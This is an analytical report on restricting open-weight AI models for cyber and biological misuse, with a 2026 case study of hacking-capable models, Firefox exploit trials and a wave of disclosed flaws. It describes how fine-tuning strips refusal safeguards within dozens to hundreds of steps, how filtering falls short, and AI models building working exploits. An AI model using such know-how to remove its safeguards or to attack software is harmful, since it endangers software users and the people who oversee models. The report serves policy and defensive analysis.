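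In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the jumps in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had ever measured. The estimate compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February, before those jumps.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that open-weight models still lagged by roughly as much as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November.

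This is only one case, and the next lag could well be longer. The leading companies may outspend their rivals, keep more methods secret or get better at preventing distillation, and developers of open-weight models may hold back their weights. The lag could instead shrink if the leaders slow down or if models reach what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where extra training stops making them much more useful. Once the best models are near the ceiling, improvements in efficiency mostly help everyone else catch up. For an attacker, the ceiling may be quite low. Phishing emails, for example, only have to be good enough to get people to click, and open-weight models could already write them.

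### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to make an open-weight model safe before release. One approach is to leave hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found the best evidence for this approach in biology. Several research teams have used it to significantly reduce what a model knows about biological threats. One team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

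An attempt to use filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and results so far suggest that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. Text supplied to a model can also make up for knowledge it lacks. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the answers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without such knowledge can find and use the right texts as well as one that has it.

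Filtering is probably harder for hacking, because attacking software and defending it require much of the same knowledge. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's own test, a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for Kimi K3. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Moonshot also found that an open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, so an attacker could have got more help from that model. AISI's later tests also suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still very capable after the filtering. Filtering could make hacking ability scarce only if all the leading developers removed much more, which would probably make their models less useful to defenders.

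### Making open weights harder to alter

Another approach is to train a model to refuse harmful requests or forget hazardous knowledge in a way that is meant to survive later changes to its weights. The usual threat is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that the defences did much worse when other researchers tested them. The best withstood only several hundred steps of training aimed at undoing them, and most failed within dozens. The defences that last longer tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

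Filtered models have done better, and some have resisted thousands of training steps. But that much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which would hardly slow a skilled criminal. The need for it might still deter a casual user, or someone who cannot obtain suitable training examples, though Casper and colleagues think it unclear how much of an obstacle finding the examples would be.

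Developers rarely publish tests of how well their open-weight models resist such changes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it for harmful purposes before release to see what it could then do. For an open-weight model, this kind of test is more informative than counting refusals. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, for example, measured only how easily a user could misuse the model through ordinary requests, so they give a lower bound on the risk.

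### Delaying the weights or vetting who receives them

A developer can also stage the release of an open-weight model by offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify a delay on safety grounds. Once Z.ai published the weights, the delay no longer protected anyone from that model. A delay also achieves less if an attacker can download a similar model from another developer in the meantime.

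Pilz and colleagues recommend giving a model's weights only to responsible researchers, which could let outsiders study the model without making it public. But each recipient has a complete copy, and a single leak could make the model available to everyone. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked after the company had given them only to approved researchers.

Some technical methods would let people run a model without having all of it in usable form. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers have reconstructed small missing parts. A developer could also use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work with data that stays encrypted. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

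### Export controls and hosting sites

An export control can stop a company from sending private weights abroad, but it has little effect on weights that anyone can already download. Its effect also depends on the developer's country. The American order that made Fable 5 unavailable would not have affected files that a Chinese company had published.

Restricting exports of American open-weight models would probably achieve little at present. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, so most attackers who couldn't get Ergo could download a better model. The argument for a restriction would be much stronger if an American company were about to publish the world's best open-weight model. The voluntary system of testing before release might not cover that model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On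 safety, it didn’t* says the White House framework reportedly does not yet cover open-source models.

The United States has also tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting the chips they can buy. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin recounts. Moonshot either got banned chips despite the controls or trained Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, without them. The controls therefore did not prevent the model, although they may have delayed it or made it more expensive. The length of any delay is unknown because nobody can observe when Moonshot would have finished without the controls.

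Governments can pressure the websites that distribute models, but Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Altered copies make this harder because people may upload them under new names. Researchers are developing ways to recognise modified versions of a model from their weights, which could help sites look for copies. A site would also have to act quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of these may be repeat downloads, but a site that acted after a month would probably be too late to stop a popular model from spreading.

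### When a dangerous model is cheap from the start

All these attempts to preserve scarcity rely on the assumption that a capability begins in a few expensive models. This is reasonable for general-purpose models but may be wrong for small models that specialise in biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-3, which OpenAI developed in the same year. At the same price for computing, AlphaFold would cost a few thousand dollars and GPT-3 several million.

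Pilz and colleagues warn that similar models could help someone develop a biological weapon. A university laboratory could afford to train one as soon as the method was known, so there might never be a period when only a few companies had the capability. Chip controls would not help, because the training needs so little computing power. Specialised data and expertise may be harder to get, and holders of the most dangerous data could restrict access to it. An attacker with such a model would still need a laboratory.

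## What a delay is worth, and what it costs those shut out

When attackers can expect an equally good open-weight model within months, restricting the original only delays their access. The delay is worth something even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide access to a model would lead to $10 million of damage a month. Keeping out every attacker for six months would prevent $60 million of damage. If defenders also used those months to halve the damage over the following two years, they would prevent another $120 million. Preparation can therefore account for most of a delay's value.

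### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag between the best models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this time, people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do with AI. She proposes it as an alternative to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. A paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recommended nonproliferation, with measures to track advanced chips, secure model weights and build safeguards into models.

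Toner accepts most of the premises behind that strategy. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to attack vital infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she disagrees that denying them the models is the only solution.

Her reason is that preventing misuse requires control over fixed capabilities, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, and these get cheaper every year. A policy can also target the frontier, which is whatever the best models can do at the time, and only a few companies can afford to train those models. Toner compares controlling a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally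 contains a little uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

She still supports limited restriction because it lengthens the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available. Forecasting the capability earlier also lengthens the buffer, and it takes nothing away from honest users. In her view, the buffer for models that help novices make known disease agents had already begun when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving such help.

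Toner doesn't promise that this strategy will work. Several threats might arrive at once, or the preparations might take too long. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Something similar has happened with hosted models. According to Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, the engineer Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos with older, publicly available Claude models by improving the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory.

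### What people can do with the time

Toner calls her list of preparations a sketch by a non-expert. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is more systematic. It distinguishes adaptation, which reduces the harm done by a capability that has already spread, from measures that affect which AI capabilities exist and who has them. Climate policy similarly separates preparing for a warmer world from cutting emissions.

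Adaptation can work at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. Police cooperation between countries might deter the gang that wants to extort money from a hospital, repairing the hospital's software might keep the gang out, and backup copies of the records would let doctors keep working. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because the prospect of it deters people.

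Remedies are especially useful when time is short, because people can prepare them without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. A city can organise both before the dangerous model exists, and both will also help after a storm.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Knowing about a danger is only the first step. Their example is smoking, which took decades to reduce after its harms were widely understood. They also recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt, so they see restriction and adaptation as complements.

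### When a delay helps defenders

A delay helps defenders only if they know about the threat, get the capability before attackers do, act on it, and get their fixes to users before the lag ends.

A developer that quietly withholds a model gives nobody else a reason to prepare. Even an announcement may leave defenders unsure how much to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that limited access makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model. If the developer announces that the model is dangerous but gives nobody access, defenders must look for flaws with weaker tools than attackers will soon have.

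Defenders who have the capability may still act too slowly. Many open-source programs depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of repairs to 629. Finding flaws is no longer the slow part, although some of those reports were probably too recent for a repair.

A repair protects only the people who install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation is shrinking. Aspen Digital cites a tracker that puts the average at less than a day. Once a flaw is public, users of the affected software may have only hours to install the fix, even if widely available AI models are still months from catching up with the restricted ones.

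### An example with 1,000 flaws

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and attackers will get a similar model in three or six months. Defenders repair a fixed percentage of the remaining flaws each month.

| Share repaired each month | Flaws left after three months | Flaws left after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 857 | 735 |
| 15% | 614 | 377 |

Three months of fixing flaws at the faster rate leaves fewer of them than six months at the slower one. At the slower rate of 5% a month, defenders would need 19 months to get down to 377 flaws, which is longer than the recent lag of four to seven months in hacking. The speed at which defenders fix flaws during a delay can therefore matter more than the delay's length.

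Both rates have some basis in practice. Bitsight (2023), a company that tracks cybersecurity risk, found that over 100,000 organisations repaired 5% of their flaws a month on average. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, an older study, found that the best organisations repaired flaws at three times the standard rate. But the standard rate varies between studies. The median time to repair a flaw was 100 days in Cyentia's study, but would be about 13 months at Bitsight's rate of 5% a month.

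Real repair work also slows down over time. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion repair records for flaws that the American government lists as already exploited by attackers. In 2025, 35% of the affected systems were still unrepaired 28 days after a flaw was listed, up from 27% the year before, and no repair was expected for 9%. A longer delay would do little for that 9% unless something else changed.

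Repairs slowed in 2025 even though organisations made more of them than ever, because the number of cases had grown almost eightfold in four years, to 527 million. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives Verizon's own figures, which are even worse. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38%, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. His employer, the security company Qualys, promotes such systems, but its data suggest that human effort alone won't be enough.

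The example is therefore optimistic in assuming that the repair rate stays the same when many new flaws are discovered. It also ignores flaws in new software. If new code added 100 flaws a month, defenders who repaired 5% a month would end a six-month delay with more flaws than they started with, about 1,265 instead of 1,000. Those who repaired 15% a month would have about 792.

Halving the number of flaws does not halve the number of successful attacks, because an attacker may need only one. If a hospital's systems contain one of the original 1,000 flaws, the chance that it remains after six months is 74% at the slower rate and 38% at the faster one. If they contain ten, and each is equally likely to get repaired, the chance that at least one remains is about 99% even at the faster rate. Such a hospital should first repair the flaws that outsiders can reach, and also prepare for a break-in.

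### Preparations that take longer than the lag

Each repaired flaw brings some benefit, even if the lag ends before defenders fix the rest. Other preparations, such as building a vaccine factory, help only once they are complete. For biological attacks, Toner suggests developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, building the capacity to produce treatments quickly, and monitoring for outbreaks. She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, which is easier to fit into a short delay because each box of masks is useful by itself.

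The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, a record that relied on years of earlier research. A six-month restriction on a model would be too short to develop and authorise a vaccine from scratch. For projects this slow, two years' warning is worth much more than a few extra months at the end, so governments should begin before any developer has a model to restrict.

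Old industrial equipment is an even harder problem. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hardware with a security flaw can stay in service for decades. No restriction on a model will last long enough for a water company to replace all its machinery. But a few months may be enough to find the vulnerable machines, disconnect some of them from the internet and practise running the plant by hand. Ee and Kraprayoon think giving defenders a head start on workarounds is much easier than fixing hardware after attacks have begun.

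They draw a warning from China's response to Covid-19. After its first lockdowns, China kept the virus largely under control for about two years. But its vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones, and many vulnerable old people had not taken them. A wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. A successful restriction on AI could likewise make preparation seem less urgent, because few people would see attacks while it lasted.

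### What honest users lose

Restricting a model blocks some beneficial uses from the first day. Anderljung and Hazell illustrate this Misuse-Use Tradeoff with a rule that a model must never write about violence, which would also stop it from helping a novelist or a critic. Later measures, such as removing a single abusive image from a website, usually burden honest users less than removing an ability from a model, which affects everyone who might have used it.

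A delay costs honest users the value of what they would have done with the model in the meantime. In the example at the start of this section, six months of restriction prevented $60 million of damage if nobody prepared. If honest users lost $10 million a month, their losses would also total $60 million, and the restriction would only break even. With the preparations, it would prevent $180 million of damage for the same loss, before counting the cost of the preparations. A government that restricts a model and then neglects defence may therefore leave society no better off.

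Some losses are hard to express in money. Bernardi and colleagues note that limiting a model's knowledge of virology could hinder scientists trying to combat disease. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that delaying a powerful model can postpone life-saving innovations. Wider access six months later would not help patients who died during the delay.

A restriction becomes harder to justify as defenders repair software and improve their emergency plans, because it prevents less harm but still shuts out honest users. Publishing the conditions for widening access would make it harder for a developer to keep a temporary restriction in place out of habit or for commercial reasons.

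### Whether restriction disarms defenders

In hacking, many of the uses lost to restriction are defensive. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restriction therefore makes people less safe. Attackers and defenders can both use a model to find flaws, but defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, control the software, and can check it before release. Saxe also says that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they want, so defenders have more to gain.

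Saxe adds that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a hosted model, because its provider can watch them and cut them off. They can use an open-weight model instead and train it further for attacks. Restricting the hosted model would then mainly affect defenders. He wants advanced hacking abilities to be widely available in hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of his argument. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead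 of days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, but says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Saxe's claim about attackers is less convincing. The criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations in 2025 and the Chinese espionage group both used hosted models, even though their provider could watch them. His claim about defenders is also uncertain. Aspen Digital shares his preference for wider access, but warns that large numbers and computing power do not help unless people know how to use them. Judging by the repair figures above, many organisations would probably respond slowly to a long list of new flaws. Saxe may be right that defenders could gain more from a model, but attackers may be quicker to use it.

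Vetted early access can keep much of the advantage he wants to preserve. A developer gives the model first to organisations whose work protects many others, such as the makers of browsers, operating systems and common open-source software. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a programme with a few dozen members could protect far more people than it admits. It could also help companies in Hugging Face's position if the developer approves their incident teams before an attack, though those teams would still have to send sensitive records to an outside company.

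Ee and Kraprayoon support early access but don't think it is enough. Hospitals, ports and water companies often lack the staff to use a powerful model, and security companies have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers. Ee and Kraprayoon would give priority to companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers, and to services whose failure would hurt the most people. Governments could pay for tools that fit how a hospital works, test them on simulated networks and send engineers to install them. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated repair for hospitals.

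This reply to Saxe is strongest at the start of a restriction, when a few software makers can do a large share of the useful work. His argument gets stronger every month, because attackers gradually find substitutes while most defenders remain shut out. A developer should therefore give more defenders access as the remaining lag shrinks, even if some are harder to vet. If it still has only a few dozen partners when a similar open-weight model appears, it will have wasted much of the head start it meant to give defenders.

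### Dependence on a few firms and states

Restriction also gives a few companies and governments power over everyone else's access. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this is especially serious for poorer countries. According to research he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and nine of those offer none of the specialised chips that AI models need. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so they must either run an open-weight model or send their data to a foreign provider. Restricting open-weight models would leave them with only the foreign provider.

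Gomes thinks that people without approved access to a model will turn to unofficial channels or providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI. As evidence, he cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used banned AI tools. These cases show that bans encourage people to look for ways round them, but not that restricting a dangerous model leads to more attacks, since few employees who secretly use a chatbot are planning an attack.

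Europe was shut out twice in 2026. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences with Mythos Preview because Anthropic had chosen mainly American partners. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders called for European independence in AI.

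The immediate loss may have been small. Fortune noted that the order left Anthropic's less powerful models available. The German technology site heise argues in *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies* that few organisations had the data and procedures needed to use Fable 5 well for security work, so losing it made little difference to their daily work. The greater harm was learning that another government could switch off a tool overnight. Aspen Digital says organisations now have to plan for losing access to the best models.

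Vetted early access can reduce the harm by including defenders abroad. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Payment Expert (2026) reported that OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 after they failed to get Mythos. Gomes expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where someone can audit it, though he would prefer to publish weights widely and build controls into the chips that run them.

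A foreign bank that passes vetting gets protection, but it still depends on the company and the government that let it in. Making access harder to withdraw would help. A commentary from the Brussels university VUB proposes guaranteed access, European data centres to run the models, and emergency procedures that do not suddenly exclude allies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a permanent forum where American and European officials can settle disputes over access. Neither proposal would bind a government that decided to break its promises, and countries outside these alliances would gain nothing.

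Open-weight models offer more independence, but Aspen Digital reports that in early July, six of the seven best were Chinese. Saxe worries about democracies running much of their infrastructure on models under China's indirect control, and wants American companies to publish stronger models even though attackers would use them too. A country that follows his advice gives up some control over misuse to depend less on a rival. Vetted access to hosted models doesn't avoid this tradeoff, because it doesn't meet the demand for independent models.

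### Why a national lead is not protection

Governments sometimes defend restrictions as a way to keep their country's AI ahead. A lead may matter in a contest between states, but misuse depends on how capable a model is in absolute terms, for example whether a gang's model is good enough to break into a hospital's systems.

Suppose that breaking into a typical hospital takes a model that scores at least 50 on some test of hacking. The best American model scores 60 and the best open-weight model 40. A year later they score 90 and 55. The American lead has grown from 20 points to 35, but the hospital is less safe than before because a gang using the open-weight model can now break in.

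If security workers had used the better model to repair the hospital's software, breaking in might require a model that scores 65, and the gang's model would not be good enough. Toner agrees that the best models can sometimes protect against weaker ones, but sees this as one part of adaptation rather than a reason to rely on nonproliferation. People still have to install the repairs in places such as water plants.

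Restrictions on chips can still reduce misuse if they slow the developers of open-weight models, because attackers then reach the dangerous score later. Toner thinks such controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters. To judge whether a control reduces misuse, a government should ask how many months it adds before attackers can use a model that scores 50, and how many hospitals will be ready by then.

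## A test case: AI models for hacking, April to October 2026

The hacking models of 2026 are the best-documented case of a restriction that gained time. From April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of a model with similar abilities. A rush of serious software flaws and break-ins followed about eight weeks after that. People have since cited these events to argue that the restriction worked, that it was unnecessary, or that its failure has only begun to show.

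### A head start for selected defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was good at most things but "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

To break into a program, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. Anthropic was more worried about exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working exploits and combine those exploits into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

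Anthropic offered these defenders up to $100 million of free use through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its members included the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

Epoch AI collected the members' first impressions in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare noticed that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which helped Cloudflare's staff decide which minor flaws to fix first.

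Fasano and colleagues report that members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and credit the programme with giving defenders a head start. But a head start protects people only once someone repairs the flaws. The best available figure for repairs covers only the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of repairs to about one in eight of those. The rate may well be higher at large companies such as Mozilla and AWS, which have paid staff to repair flaws.

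### Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of its time

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders no head start if attackers could already get equally good help elsewhere. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to the public, did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe followed.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

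The two models had looked alike for two reasons. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that defenders received. Several tests were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum. Harder tests showed a difference between them. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in three of ten.

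The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But members also had a great deal of money to spend on the search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. (Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this proves less than it might seem to.)

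The curl project was a harder test because its code, which programs use to transfer data, is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also pointed out in June that security researchers could already find many such bugs without Mythos.

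Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Fewer false alarms help a team with hundreds of reports to check. In the earlier formula, q₀/q₁ was probably fairly high for finding flaws and low for exploiting them, so withholding the model mainly denied attackers the ability to turn a flaw into an attack. Defenders might have done much of their searching with other models if somebody had paid for it.

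### A similar model that anyone can download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said the model was so capable that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model.

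Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models that were nearly as good at hacking as the best models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it needs much less memory to run.

The two-week delay was about a tenth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It was too short for most repairs, but Z.ai also invited the maintainers of open-source software to have a GLM model scan their code. The company said its models had found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that runs most servers).

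According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, Z.ai used systems to screen requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor its work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training remains in place once someone downloads the weights. The safeguards proved weak in tests by Anthropic and Epoch AI.

The table compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models. Z.ai's results come from the journalists Baptista and Chen, and Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Anthropic's.

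| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Attack-development tasks in two hours | Z.ai | 105 | 181 (Mythos 5) |
| Attack-development tasks in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Exploits built in 410 attempts | Anthropic | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |

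GLM-5.3's narrow lead on CyberGym means little. In this test, a model must crash a program using a description of an old flaw in it, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models have more or less reached its ceiling. On the tests of exploit development, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, which completed more tasks in two hours than GLM-5.3 did in six.

But Mythos 5 came out in June, and Project Glasswing's head start depended on how long it took another model to match Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. Chance could easily produce that gap, which was six successes with 410 attempts each. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench was also close to the 57.2% that CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview in July.

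Other evidence puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry found it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, predate Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Its average success rate was therefore at most 23%. Mythos Preview averaged 29.2% on a similar Irregular test, although the tasks may differ in difficulty.

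CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. That ranking compares GLM-5.3 with other models people could download, so it is a better guide to marginal risk than a comparison with Mythos Preview. Together, the tests suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but was less reliable at carrying out a whole attack.

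### Six Firefox releases in a row

In October, Epoch AI reported what GLM-5.3 could do to software then in use. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the browser's public code before most users receive the update. Security workers call this interval the patch gap. During it, an attacker can read the fix, work out what the flaw was, and attack users who don't have the update yet.

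Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on every version of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, giving the model up to 48 hours per version and only information that was public when that version came out. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for all six versions, the fastest in 12 hours. Each exploit would have let an attacker read files on a person's computer if that person merely visited a web page. The experiments ran offline and harmed nobody.

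Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 overall on Firefox, including the work of building a realistic test environment. The larger figure is a better estimate of an attacker's cost for a first attempt, and it would deter most amateurs. After paying that initial cost, a criminal group could attack each new version for about $1,000. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker who needed two days would have about five days before the next update, even against people who install each update at once.

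Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not think this shows that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due to be released a few days later, looked stronger on early tests.

The trial complicates the case for giving defenders early access. Mozilla was a member of Project Glasswing and had used Mythos Preview for months, yet an open-weight model could still break into each new release. Some of the attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and Mozilla repaired on 27 October. Defenders who find flaws faster also publish more repairs, and attackers can use each one to help them target users who don't have the update yet. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to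 ship.

The trial does not show how many criminals are doing the same. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Black October

In the third week of October, so many serious flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?*, by the programmer Silcock (2026), lists, among others, flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and in GitLab, where programmers store and test their code.

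Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the newsletter AINews, gives more detail, but it is second-hand and warrants some caution. The PHP flaw, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The GitLab flaw had the highest possible severity rating and had been in the software since 2014. Both became public on 21 or 22 October. According to Smith's *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine* (2026), GitLab had already fixed 24 flaws on 12 October, including one with the highest rating.

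None of this ties the PHP or GitLab flaws to a particular model, including GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about eight weeks. It also doesn't show that attackers found them, because a defender who finds an old flaw and reports it also adds to the list. One of the few discoveries linked to a named model involved a hosted model. The Indian company eMudhra, which issued certificates that verify websites' identities, had used trivially weak keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher said that Claude broke them after a single request, but breaking a key of 4 would not have required Mythos.

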